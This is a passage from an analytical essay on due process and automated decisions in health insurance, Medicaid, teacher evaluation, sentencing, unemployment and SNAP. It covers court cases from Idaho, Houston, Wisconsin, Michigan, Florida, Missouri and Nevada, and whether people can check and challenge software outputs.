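California already had a rule that only a licensed physician or other health professional who was competent to evaluate the clinical issues could refuse a request as medically unnecessary. The patients suing Cigna accuse it of breaking this rule. But a doctor who signed a batch of denials without reading them could argue that she met the rule because she was competent to evaluate them.

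Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, makes that argument much harder to sustain. It bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional who decides must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Any software an insurer uses in the review must also consider such individual information and may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

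Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, focuses on how the doctor decides. Before an insurer denies a claim or a prior authorization request as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the case individually, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Signing a batch of denials without reading them would plainly violate the law, but a director who reads a program's recommendation and a page of notes, considers both and agrees may well comply.

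California's law would help the woman with the family history of cancer more, because the doctor reviewing her case would have to consider that history. But it does not expressly require the insurer to request a record that the clinic failed to send, and neither does Colorado's general standard. A physician might also try to comply by reading only a software summary of the chart, which could leave out the family history.

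Neither law protects everyone in its state. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans, so a patient in Lokken's position probably could not rely on either law. ERISA, the federal statute on employee benefits, largely exempts employers' self-insured plans from state insurance law.

### The reply that software only approves

Insurers respond that software never denies a request. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, UnitedHealth's chief financial officer says that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care, and Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements. Cohere Health, the WISeR contractor in Texas, claims that it uses its technology only to automate approvals. If this is correct, the worst outcome a patient can get from the software is that her request goes to a doctor, which is what critics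 of automation usually want.

Stacie Sutter, an executive at a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, accepts that this is technically true but objects that software "determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. Its software approves 700 at once and sends the other 300 to physicians, who deny 90. The software has denied no requests, but its sorting gave 700 of them no risk of denial and the other 300 a 30 percent risk.

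Whether this harms patients depends on how the insurer handled requests before. If physicians used to review all 1,000, the software has spared 700 people a delay and a possible mistake. If the insurer used to pay without prior review, as original Medicare mostly did for the services in WISeR, the software has exposed 300 people to a new risk. The patients suing Cigna similarly allege that PxDx let the company deny the kinds of claims it had previously paid.

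Routing can also affect the physician's judgment. Sutter points out that physicians now see only the requests the software could not approve, rather than a random sample. A doctor who knows this may start to treat the referral itself as evidence against the request, much as participants in experiments on automation bias follow a machine's advice. An insurer could test for this by adding some unmarked, automatically approved requests to the physicians' work. If the physicians denied 30 percent of those too, a patient's chance of refusal would depend much more on whether the software sent her request to a doctor than on her medical condition.

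Doctors who submit requests could reduce the risk by including the evidence the software checks for, but according to Sutter, insurers often treat its criteria as a trade secret. A doctor who does not know that a missing test result will send her patient's request to a reviewer has no particular reason to attach the result. The agency in *Mathews*, by contrast, told claimants what information mattered.

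### Regulating the software as a product

The legal scholar Jennifer Oliva would put the main duties on the companies that make this software. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, reviews her forthcoming article, *Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms in the Shadow of ERISA*. Oliva's article cites a survey in which 84 percent of health insurers used AI or machine learning. She proposes that states regulate coverage algorithms somewhat as the federal government regulates high-risk medical devices. A new state office, staffed with data scientists and health researchers, would have to validate a program before any insurer used it and monitor it afterwards. Vendors would have to disclose enough to support patients' appeals, and private parties could sue.

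Oliva would regulate vendors partly to avoid conflict with ERISA, which overrides many state laws that relate to employee benefit plans. States can generally still regulate products that those plans buy. Oliva concedes that courts might not accept this distinction, but she argues that her law would then still cover most kinds of plan, excluding only employers' self-insured ones.

The proposal applies the view that safeguards belong on the system. Like the auditors of averaged debts, the state office would need primary evidence, in this case the patients' records behind a sample of flagged bills. It would have to read them to learn how often a PxDx mismatch meant that care was unnecessary. The records could show that the program was too unreliable to support denials on its own. Even if the program passed, the woman with the family history could still be one of the exceptions. Monahan describes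 nothing in the proposal that would make a doctor open her record before signing the denial.

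## Can a claimant question a machine's output?

In *Goldberg*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave welfare recipients the right to confront and cross-examine the witnesses against them. When the adverse evidence is a score, there may be no such witness. If a program flags a patient's bill, she cannot ask it why it ignored her family history, and the doctor who signed the denial may not know. But she can question the people who chose the data, wrote the program and acted on its output, and she or an expert may be able to test the data, the program and the output themselves.

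### What there is to test

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home. An assessor interviews the participant and someone who knows her, rates her needs on a form, and enters the ratings into software that calculates her annual budget. *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, a 2016 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, gives the figures for one woman, K.C. The software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought her budget to $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

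K.C. might dispute the *input data*. The assessor may have entered the wrong living situation, or recorded that she needs "assistance" using the toilet when she needs "total support". A reviewer can check this without technical help if they have a copy of the entries and evidence from her carers.

She might also dispute the *rule or model*. Anyone with the list of amounts can check the addition, but she would need a statistician and the data behind the figure to find out whether $3,190.68 is a reasonable deduction for her age.

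A deduction that is right on average may be wrong for K.C., who may need far more care than other people her age. Her family and doctor could explain this to a reviewer with no technical training, as long as the reviewer knows what the software assumed. Income averaging goes wrong in the same way, because it assumes that a person's earnings are steady.

Finally, she might question the *people who built or used the software*. The assessor can explain why he chose a rating. A manager can say whether anyone tested the program, and the official who made the decision can say what else he read. These are ordinary questions, though she may need an expert to assess some of the answers.

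### Idaho's scoring booklet

Idaho changed its formula in July 2011, and many budgets fell. According to Midpage, the notices to participants stated the new amount without explaining the decrease. The participants' lawyer told Courthouse News Service that the state had refused to show anyone the formula until the participants sued. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the notices were inadequate because participants could not prepare a response without knowing why their budgets had gone down.

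A participant could appeal, but the first stage was an informal review of her case file by a program manager. The manager could raise the budget only if the participant's "health and safety" required it, a phrase that neither the statute nor any regulation defined. If the manager refused, the participant was not told why.

By 2016 the state had agreed to disclose its budget formula and the data behind it. The remaining dispute was about a 20-page booklet that assessors used to rate a person's abilities on tasks such as "says last name when asked". Assessors copied the scores by hand onto worksheets and added them up, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at particular questions and answers but could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing.

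The court held that this violated due process. Without the booklet, participants could not prove a mistake in it or effectively cross-examine an assessor who insisted that the ratings were accurate. The publisher feared that disclosure would reduce sales and let participants prepare their answers in advance. Applying *Mathews*, the court decided that the risk of error outweighed these concerns, which the state could reduce by disclosing only the relevant scoring pages under a confidentiality order.

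The lawsuit also revealed how the state had built its formula. The state began with the records of 3,512 participants, but so many contained errors or gaps that its statistical software could use only 733, about a fifth. The state's own analyst found that one region was substantially underrepresented. State officials estimated that 10 to 15 percent of participants, or 360 to 540 people in a program of about 3,600, might get too small a budget, but nobody had checked how many actually did.

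Before the state abolished human reconsideration of budgets, 62 percent of the budgets that went through it increased. This suggests that reviewers who could change the figure often found a reason to do so, although it does not give an error rate for budgets that were not reconsidered.

The court held that the unreliable formula itself violated due process, and ordered the state to plan improvements and regular testing. If the state had only given participants access to the booklet, they could have corrected their ratings, but the software would still have applied the same faulty amounts to the corrected ratings.

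### When the publisher says no

To comply with a settlement, Idaho chose a new assessment with 49 items. For each item, an assessor would rate the type of support a person needed, how often and for how long each day. The state proposed a notice listing every item, rating and scoring key. The participants also wanted access to the assessors' manual if their budgets fell. The publisher, a professional association, sold the manual on its website but would not let the state give it to participants under any circumstances.

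In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), a judge refused to let the state withhold the assessors' manual throughout the process. Only the manual explained what to consider when rating items such as "interacting with community members", so a participant who had her ratings but not the manual could not show that the assessor had departed from its instructions. As an alternative, the judge suggested that independent assessors with access to the manual could help participants and testify for them if necessary.

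*Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), by the ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers represent the participants, reports that the court confirmed this ruling in March 2024. In June 2023, the publisher had already let its contract expire with the company that runs Idaho's assessments, and it would renew only if no one but trained assessors used the manual. After the rulings, the state had to start again with a different assessment. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) held the state in contempt for delaying the new system, but did not blame it for choosing this assessment, since nobody had foreseen the dispute. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) describes the state as back at "square one".

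Disclosure has therefore kept participants waiting years for a better system, although the settlement lets them return to the budgets they had before the old formula if those were higher. A state could avoid much of this delay by asking, before it chooses a product, whether the people it assesses may see the instructions.

### Houston's teacher scores

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers with software from SAS, a private company. The software compared their pupils' progress in tests with the state average. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) explains that each teacher's result was divided by its standard error, which measures how much the result might vary by chance. A teacher whose final score was below −2 was rated "well below" average. With a standard error of 2, a result of −3.98 gives a score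 of −1.99, while −4.02 gives −2.01 and falls into the lower category. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between two such scores. The district wanted to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

A teacher facing dismissal had nearly all the protections that *Goldberg* requires. Texas law gave her the right to have a representative, to have a hearing, to present evidence and to cross-examine every adverse witness. The district also gave her a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to her, showing how much of their teaching it attributed to her. She could check that list without technical help.

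Teachers could not check their scores. SAS, which calculated them, kept its equations and code secret even from the school district, which never audited the results. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having more access to the code than any teacher would. Each score also depended on data about other teachers and pupils, so a teacher who proved one mistake still could not tell whether the rest was correct. The district would not promptly correct a single score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of everyone, which might change other teachers' results.

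The court compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed after drug tests. In *Banks v. FAA* (1982), an appeals court had ruled for the controllers because a laboratory had destroyed their urine samples and the samples could not be retested. The controllers could cross-examine the laboratory's director, but he could not tell them whether somebody had mixed up the samples. Cross-examining a witness about software has the same limitation if the witness knows only how the software usually works.

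The court accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but if the district could not use secret software while respecting due process, it would have to stop basing dismissals on it. The ruling only allowed the claim to go to trial. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the parties settled that October. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on such scores because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

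The court rejected the teachers' claim that the scores did not measure good teaching, because the Constitution requires only a rational connection between a policy and its purpose, and allows governments to use "blunt tools". Its ruling on procedure concerned whether SAS had calculated each score correctly from the right data. A correctly calculated score can still be unfair to a teacher with an unusual class, and she would have to persuade the hearing officer of that.

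### Arkansas and the notice owed to the public

Arkansas used nurses' assessments to decide how much help disabled people received at home, then switched to an algorithm. Several recipients claimed that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. The state's highest court upheld a temporary order in their favour in 2017.

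The recipients then won a ruling about a different kind of notice. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports that a county judge barred the algorithm because the state had not adequately notified the public before adopting it for a program of about 8,800 people. Public notice lets people object to a rule and can expose a bad assumption before anybody loses care, but a recipient cannot learn from it which of her answers reduced her hours.

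Such a victory may also be temporary. The state adopted a new rule while its appeal was pending, and the judge lifted the ban. The Arkansas Supreme Court therefore dismissed the appeal as moot in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)* (2019). The litigation did not establish what an individual recipient must be able to see or whom she may question.

### A secret score at sentencing

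In *Loomis*, by contrast, Wisconsin's highest court upheld the use of a risk score whose method was secret. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) explains that Eric Loomis's pre-sentence report rated him at high risk of three kinds of reoffending, and that the developer of COMPAS would not disclose its algorithm. Neither Loomis nor the sentencing judge knew how the program weighed its information. Loomis argued that he therefore could not challenge the score, but all seven justices rejected his claim.

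The court reasoned that Loomis could check the information about him because he had the report and could compare its recorded answers with his criminal history. If the report had listed five arrests when he had two, he could have proved the mistake. But he could not find out how much each arrest raised his score, so he could not argue that the program gave arrests too much weight.

A defendant could argue that the software does not suit the local population without seeing its algorithm. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the justices noted that Wisconsin had not tested and calibrated the software for its own population. A judge can understand without reading code that a program tested elsewhere may be less accurate in Wisconsin. In a separate opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson wrote that sentencing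 judges must set out a meaningful process of reasoning about such scores on the record. That would help a defendant challenge how the judge used the score, but not the score itself.

The Houston court distinguished *Loomis* as a case in which the score did not determine the outcome. Houston's school district also called its scores only one factor, but the judge did not believe that a hearing officer could freely disregard the number the district used to identify ineffective teachers. How officials use a score matters more than whether their policy calls it advisory. A high risk score may also heavily influence a sentencing judge, and a defendant would have difficulty proving that it did.

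### Explaining the procedure actually applied

European law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes alone. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her a poor credit risk.

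The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. A general brochure about credit scoring would not be enough, and neither would a complex formula she could not understand. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

This could help the loan applicant whose lender divided six months' earnings by 12. She would see the mistake if the lender told her that she needed 3,000 a month and that it had credited her with 2,000, but not if it said only "increase your income".

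Trade secrecy does not automatically override this right. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled that national law may not impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets. SCHUFA had cited trade secrecy when it withheld the details of its scores.

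This arrangement prevents a company from deciding for itself what is secret, but a customer may have to rely on an official who knows nothing about her. The official could confirm that the explanation matches the software without noticing that the software's assumption is false in her case, so she still needs to know the assumption.

### Testing processes instead of witnesses

Legal scholars have asked whether rules of evidence developed around human witnesses suit machines. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Andrea Roth argues that a machine's output can mislead because of a false assumption in its design, a wrong input, a malfunction or an unclear presentation, much as an absent witness may have lied, misperceived, forgotten or spoken ambiguously. Her proposed safeguards include access to the machine before trial, disclosure of its other relevant outputs and, in some cases, testimony from the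 people responsible for it.

A claimant with a working copy of the software can learn a lot without seeing the code. K.C.'s representative could change "assistance" to "total support", see how much the budget increased, and concentrate on the ratings that mattered most. This would be much harder with Houston's software, because changing one teacher's data could require rerunning the analysis for the whole district.

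Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn go further in *Beyond the Witness* (2019). They distinguish testimony from evidence that a standardized process produces, such as a photograph or a laboratory result. They argue that when evidence comes from such a process, the opposing party should be able to examine and test the process, and courts should rely less on cross-examining whoever presents the result. The drug tests in *Banks* illustrate this, because the controllers would have learned more from another test of the same sample than from any answer from the director.

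The argument is weaker when the input comes from a person's judgment. Rerunning Idaho's calculation would give the same budget even if the assessor had misunderstood what K.C. could do. To discover that mistake, a reviewer would have to question the assessor and the people who care for K.C.

Proposed Rule 707 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The court could admit the output only if it met the standards for experts in Rule 702, which require sufficient data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. Rule 707 would not cover the output of simple scientific instruments.

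The federal judiciary published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The rule would need the approval of the Judicial Conference and the U.S. Supreme Court, and Congress could block it, so on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. It would do little directly for benefit claimants, because agency hearings generally do not follow the federal rules of evidence. Even if a judge found a method reliable, the opposing party would not necessarily get the data or a person to question.

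### When software shapes the record

Software can affect a case by determining what officials write down, even if it doesn't calculate a score. The Social Security Administration developed the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT, for officials who decide disability claims. It takes them through the steps that agency policy requires and uses their entries to produce a written explanation of the decision.

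This makes an official less likely to skip a required question and lets a later reviewer follow the reasoning. But the explanation still organizes the evidence around the software's questions. Suppose a tool of this kind includes a question about how much a claimant can lift, and the official enters ten kilograms, but nothing prompts him to add that, according to her doctor's notes, she has to lie down for two hours afterwards.

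A claimant could expose the omission without access to the software, by comparing the explanation with her medical notes or asking the official why he left out the two hours. But a reviewer is unlikely to do either unprompted, because the explanation looks like the official's own reasoning.

Idaho's notices had a similar problem. The software automatically transferred the assessment results to the notice, and the state proposed adding boxes in which the assessor could explain why a rating had changed. By ticking one box, the assessor would state that she had "observed or verified" the change. The court pointed out that she could tick it after relying entirely on what somebody else had told her, without naming that person or giving any details, which would leave the participant no way to answer the claim. The court suggested separate boxes for changes the assessor had observed and changes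 she had verified, and an explanation of how she had verified them.

### Who could use the source code?

One objection to disclosure is that few claimants could use it. Idaho provides strong evidence for this. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the budget notice, and that none could gather the documents for an appeal without a lot of help. Preparing an appeal took hours, and the hearing usually lasted two to four hours. In 2015, 859 participants had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative, and publishing source code alone would not have helped any of them.

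The court recognized this problem and ordered the state to plan how to get every participant a commitment from a suitable representative before an official reviewed her budget and confirmed a reduction. Someone who knew the participant and had the scoring pages did not have to be a programmer to notice that the assessor had credited her with a skill she did not have.

Lawyers and experts can use technical material that claimants cannot, and one investigation can help many people. In 2016 the Idaho court awarded the participants' lawyers $400,234 in fees for about four years of work. That is about $111 for each of the 3,600 participants, and the work exposed the missing data and the lack of testing. This reply to the objection is convincing for class actions and audits, but less so for a claimant who is alone and doesn't know that others have the same problem.

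Claimants may also be wrong to ask for source code. The expert in Houston had access to some of it but could not reproduce the scores without the data and the other parts of the method. Nobody needs the code to dispute a rating or a living situation. Agencies could give every claimant her inputs, the main assumptions and the effect of changing them, and reserve the code, data and test results for experts who agree to keep them confidential.

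Whatever the claimant or the expert finds, a hearing officer may have limited power to act on it. In Idaho, a hearing officer could send a case back to the official who had rejected the care plan, but he could not change the participant's budget himself.

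## Can a later appeal repair an empty first review?

In *Mathews* and *Dixon*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted limited procedure at the start because the person could have a full hearing afterwards. The same argument can be made for automated decisions. If a tribunal can later take evidence and settle the facts, a first review based only on the file may do little harm.

There is a good economic case for leaving fact-finding to the appeal, because finding facts is expensive and people do not dispute most decisions. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 automated decisions, 500 of them wrong, and checking one against primary evidence costs 200. Checking them all would cost 2,000,000, or 4,000 for each error found. If only 600 people appeal, including 400 of the 500 with a wrong decision, checking their cases would cost 120,000, or 300 for each error found. People who appeal can also often say which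 fact is wrong and where the evidence is.

An appeal repairs an error only if the person appeals, the ruling comes soon enough to prevent or undo the harm, and the appeal body establishes the facts for itself. If each step succeeds for four in five of the people who reach it, appeals repair 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, of the errors. If only about one in nine people appeal, as with Medicare Advantage denials, even a perfect appeal body leaves most errors uncorrected.

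### People who do not appeal

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud. When a claimant's records did not match an employer's, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not answer within ten days, it could find her guilty of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. Claimants who later sued said the software also averaged a quarter's earnings across its weeks. The agency could order a claimant to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and collect the debt from her wages and tax refunds.

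The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85 percent were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and 44 percent of those were still wrong. In total, about 44,000 of the nearly 63,000 findings were false. The error rate may have been lower where staff took part because they caught mistakes, or because they handled a different mix of cases.

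A right to appeal did not prevent this. The agency sent many questionnaires and notices to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund, long after the 30 days for an appeal had passed. The state then argued that they had also missed the deadline for suing, but the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019) that the time to sue ran from the date the state took the money. In 2022 the court held that they could seek damages for a violation of due process under the state constitution. The state agreed that October to settle for $20 million, about seven years after the agency had stopped making fraud findings by software alone.

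A person who receives a notice may still not learn enough from it to appeal. In 2023 Florida resumed its annual checks of who qualified for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and began ending coverage. Several families sued over the termination notices. According to Florida Health Justice Project's *FHJP Court Victory* (2026), a fact sheet from one of the groups representing them, the state argued that due process did not require a notice to include individual facts or explain the law. It said that the public is presumed to know the law, and that people could get more information from a call center or a local office.

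Judge Marcia Morales Howard of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled against the state in *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026). She found that the notices "border on the incomprehensible" (quoted in National Health Law Program, *Case Explainer*). Her order requires each notice to include the household size and income behind the decision, the Tampa Bay Times reports in *Florida failed to give due process to thousands kicked off Medicaid* (2026). The state must also tell people who have already lost coverage about their right to a hearing, and give them a way to claim for medical bills if it cut them off by mistake.

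These details matter for the same reason they do in a notice of an averaged debt. A mother of three who reads that the state counted two people in her household can send in the birth certificates. The ruling applies whether an official or a program made the mistake, so it would also help someone whose income a program had miscalculated.

The judgment came in January 2026, but some members of the class had lost coverage in the spring of 2023. WLRN's *Court rules Florida Medicaid termination letters fly in face of federal law* (2026) reports that roughly 500,000 people should get new notices, while Law360's *Chianne D. et al v. Weida et al* (2023), a running summary of the case, refers to more than a million enrollees. In March the court refused to pause its order but gave the state more time. The National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida* reports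 that a federal appeals court upheld the ruling on 4 November 2026. The organization represents the plaintiffs, so readers may want to check its account against the opinion. Even a complete victory only lets these people begin an appeal they should have been able to begin in 2023.

### Denials for want of an interview

Applicants for SNAP food assistance in Missouri had to complete an interview. With federal permission, the state had stopped scheduling most interviews and told people to phone a call center instead. If an applicant had not completed an interview within 30 days, the state's software denied the application, no matter how often the applicant had called. Applicants lost benefits this way without anyone misjudging their evidence.

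Mary Holmes, who has throat cancer and a lung disease, had no internet access. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri's May 2024 *Order* in *Holmes v. Knodell* describes her January 2022 application. She paid a relative to drive her to an office, where staff would not interview her. She then telephoned, heard that 472 people were ahead of her, and waited two hours without reaching anyone. The next day, 692 people were ahead of her. The state denied her application in February, though it never disputed that she was eligible.

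She was one of many. In July 2023, callers waited more than fifty minutes on average, and the system turned away 64,053 calls to the interview line. Over the year, the state denied almost 60,000 applications because the applicants had not been interviewed.

An ordinary appeal probably would not have helped Holmes. If the hearing officer asked only whether she had completed an interview within 30 days, the answer would have been no. The software had applied the rule correctly to a true fact. The denial was unfair because she had called repeatedly, and the rule did not take those calls into account. The court held that these denials violated the SNAP statute and due process. Applying *Mathews*, it gave great weight to the loss of food and found that the system created a high risk of denying eligible people.

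While the case was under way, the applicants' lawyers could tell the state's lawyers directly about people who were having trouble getting an interview. The state promptly scheduled interviews for just over three dozen of them. This remedy worked for nearly everyone who had a lawyer to use it, but they were a tiny fraction of the people who needed it. The state argued that the case was moot once the individual plaintiffs had received their interviews. The judge disagreed, because the plaintiffs would have to get through to the same call center whenever their benefits came up for renewal.

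A year later he found no progress. In March 2025 callers to the interview line still waited almost 50 minutes on average. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *Order* (2025) requires the state to answer 90 percent of callers within 20 minutes and to reject no more than 20 percent of applications for lack of an interview. It also bars the state from rejecting an applicant for this reason if she made reasonable attempts to be interviewed. Her attempts count as reasonable if, for example, the phone system turned her away more than once or kept her on hold for over 15 minutes twice.

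That last rule makes the phone system's call records relevant evidence, so a reviewer who never speaks to the applicant can use them to see that a denial is wrong. The system already recorded the calls, but nobody had to consult the records before denying an application.

It is unclear whether the state has met the 20 percent limit. The applicants' lawyers write in NCLEJ's *SNAP Advocates Defend Victories in Lawsuit Over Missouri SNAP Dysfunction* that in September 2025, 37 percent of denied applications failed only for lack of an interview. The judge set his limit as a share of all applications, not just those the state denied, so compliance depends on the share it denied. If the state denied half of all applications, the lawyers' figure would equal 18.5 percent of the total, but at a denial rate of 60 percent it would equal 22 percent and exceed the limit. The judge's orders sometimes switch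 between the two measures.

### Why the telephone queue did not clear

Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, used the call center data from the lawsuit to study why the queues lasted. Federal guidance on SNAP call centers mentions a standard staffing formula called Erlang-A, which assumes that a caller who hangs up never calls again. That may be reasonable for a shop, whose customers can buy elsewhere, but someone who needs food will usually call back, so abandoned calls add to later queues.

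At one call center with 52 staff, the researchers counted about 2,930 calls a day. They estimate that only about 620 came from people newly seeking benefits. The rest came from people who were redialing, calling again with missing documents or renewing their benefits.

Their model leads to a simple result for an overloaded call center. Let *N* be the number of new applicants per day, *S* the number of successful interviews that staff complete per day, and *r* the share of enrolled people who later return to renew. In the long run, the number who give up for good each day is

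*N* − *S* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 600 new people apply each day, staff complete 1,000 successful interviews a day, and half of the people they enroll come back to renew. Renewals take up half of the interviews, which leaves 500 for new applicants, so 100 people a day give up.

In this formula, the number of people who give up does not depend on how patient callers are. If everyone redialed more often, the queue would grow until 100 people a day were again giving up. An applicant who keeps calling improves her own chances only by taking a place someone else would have had. Telling people to be persistent therefore cannot solve the problem, and neither can a legal remedy that moves a few of them to the front.

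The state could reduce the number by hiring staff, shortening interviews or requiring renewals less often. In the example, suppose it doubled the time between renewals and people otherwise left the program at the same rate. The share who return would fall from a half to a third. Staff could then interview about 667 new applicants a day, more than the 600 who apply, so nobody would have to give up.

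The call center with 52 staff would need 125 to bring the average wait below a minute according to the standard formula, Erlang-A, and 194 according to the researchers' model. Across four call centers and two targets, the standard formula fell short by 0 to 84.6 percent. The highest figure deserves little weight because it comes from a center where callers waited only about four minutes and the formula fitted the data badly. The data also did not identify callers who redialed, so the researchers inferred their behavior from the court's findings and patterns in daily call volumes. This makes the staffing numbers rough, although the mechanism is convincing.

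Daw and colleagues connect their results to the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's work on disability benefits. Mashaw argued that appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors, and that an agency therefore owes people good management as well as hearings. In Missouri, a manager with the call records could have seen the problem long before a court did.

Courts may also lose the power to enforce deadlines. In 2024 a federal judge ordered Alaska to process SNAP applications on time. KYUK's *Federal judge sides with state in Alaskans' lawsuit over SNAP delays* (2026) reports that she ended the order in May 2026, holding that individuals cannot sue to enforce the SNAP statutes. The state had argued that a 2025 U.S. Supreme Court decision required this result. According to the state's last report to the court, it was processing 29 percent of applications on time and taking 47 days on average,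 while the law allows seven to 30. The applicants plan to appeal. The Missouri ruling is less vulnerable to the same argument because it also rests on due process and disability law.

### Signing findings that software wrote

Nevada tried generative AI because of delays in its unemployment appeals. Four years after the pandemic, the state still had more than 10,000 appeals outstanding, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. About 1,500 dated from the pandemic itself, and waiting that long can harm someone without wages as much as losing the appeal.

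In Nevada, a state employee called a referee hears both sides of an unemployment appeal and decides it. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes a new process in which software transcribes the video hearing. A Google system then compares the transcript with the law and earlier cases and recommends a decision, which the referee checks. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* explains that the system looks up passages in a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals instead of relying only on what the language model learned in training. That should reduce mistakes about the law, but the database contains nothing about what happened to a particular claimant.

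The claimant still gets a hearing before a person who can find facts, which many reviews of automated decisions don't offer. But software now writes the first draft of the findings. If the referee signs that draft without going back to the evidence, the findings resemble the staff-written ones that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *Morgan* in 1938.

The state tested the system on old appeals. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not use all the documents in a case. The agency's director said that both problems had been fixed. The contract requires 90 percent of the system's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. At that rate, a backlog of 10,000 appeals would produce up to 1,000 wrong drafts for referees to catch. Workers who judge drafts without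 rereading the evidence may also approve some that are well written but false, which would make the true error rate higher.

Officials said the system could produce a ruling in 5 minutes, while a referee takes between 10 minutes and several hours. Human review adds 10 to 30 minutes, so a simple appeal could take longer than before. The system saves time on complicated appeals, where a referee would have to reread the most to find a mistake.

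A later court may not be able to correct what the referee misses. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) cites a warning from experts quoted in Ars Technica that a Nevada district court "cannot substitute its own judgment for the judgment of the appeal referee". Before going to court, a claimant can ask the state's Board of Review to review the case. The board may take more evidence, but it can also decide on the existing record. If the case then goes to court, the court generally defers to the earlier findings of fact.

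The harm from this deference depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose an employer dismissed a warehouse worker for lateness. She testifies that her supervisor had let her start at nine, but the supervisor denies it.

- The draft states that she admitted being drunk, which nobody said at the hearing. Even a deferential court can reject this finding, because no evidence supports it. Somebody has to compare the ruling with the transcript and point it out.
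- She said "I did not know I was due at eight", but the transcription software dropped the word "not". The record now supports a false finding. A judge who reads it carefully will still be misled, and only the recording would reveal the error.
- The draft states that she was less believable than her supervisor. His testimony supports that finding, so a court will almost certainly leave it alone.

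The last example is the most troubling. Courts defer to referees on such questions because the referee watched both witnesses. If software decided which witness to believe from a transcript, and the referee signed without forming a view, that reason no longer applies. The court can't tell, because the ruling looks the same as any other.

Nevada could reduce the risk with two small changes. Referees could write down their findings on each disputed fact at the end of the hearing, before opening the draft, and the agency could keep the recording and the draft with the case. According to a report that Pasquale quotes, the agency already plans to investigate the discrepancy whenever a referee disagrees with a recommendation and revises it. These investigations could help improve the software, but they could also make busy referees reluctant to disagree if they are questioned only when they do.

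Pasquale would go further and require decision-makers to do the thinking themselves. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a minister who had to consider people's representations before deciding whether to protect a sacred site. The minister read a summary of important material, and the judges held that this was not enough because he would then be considering "someone else's view" of the representations. The duty came from a particular statute's wording, so the case does not settle what a referee must do. Pasquale also notes that British and Australian courts can set aside a decision if an official failed to exercise his own discretion, while American law has no equivalent doctrine.

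In March 2026, the tool was due to launch in Nevada within weeks. A later opinion article, The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, describes it as already in use and objects that claimants cannot opt out. Figures on how often referees change the tool's drafts, and how often the Board of Review changes the resulting rulings, would be the first real evidence of whether referees are checking the drafts.

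### Correct rulings that changed nothing else

Australia's Robodebt scheme had an appeal body that could decide the facts afresh. Some claimants won their appeals, but the scheme carried on for more than two and a half years.

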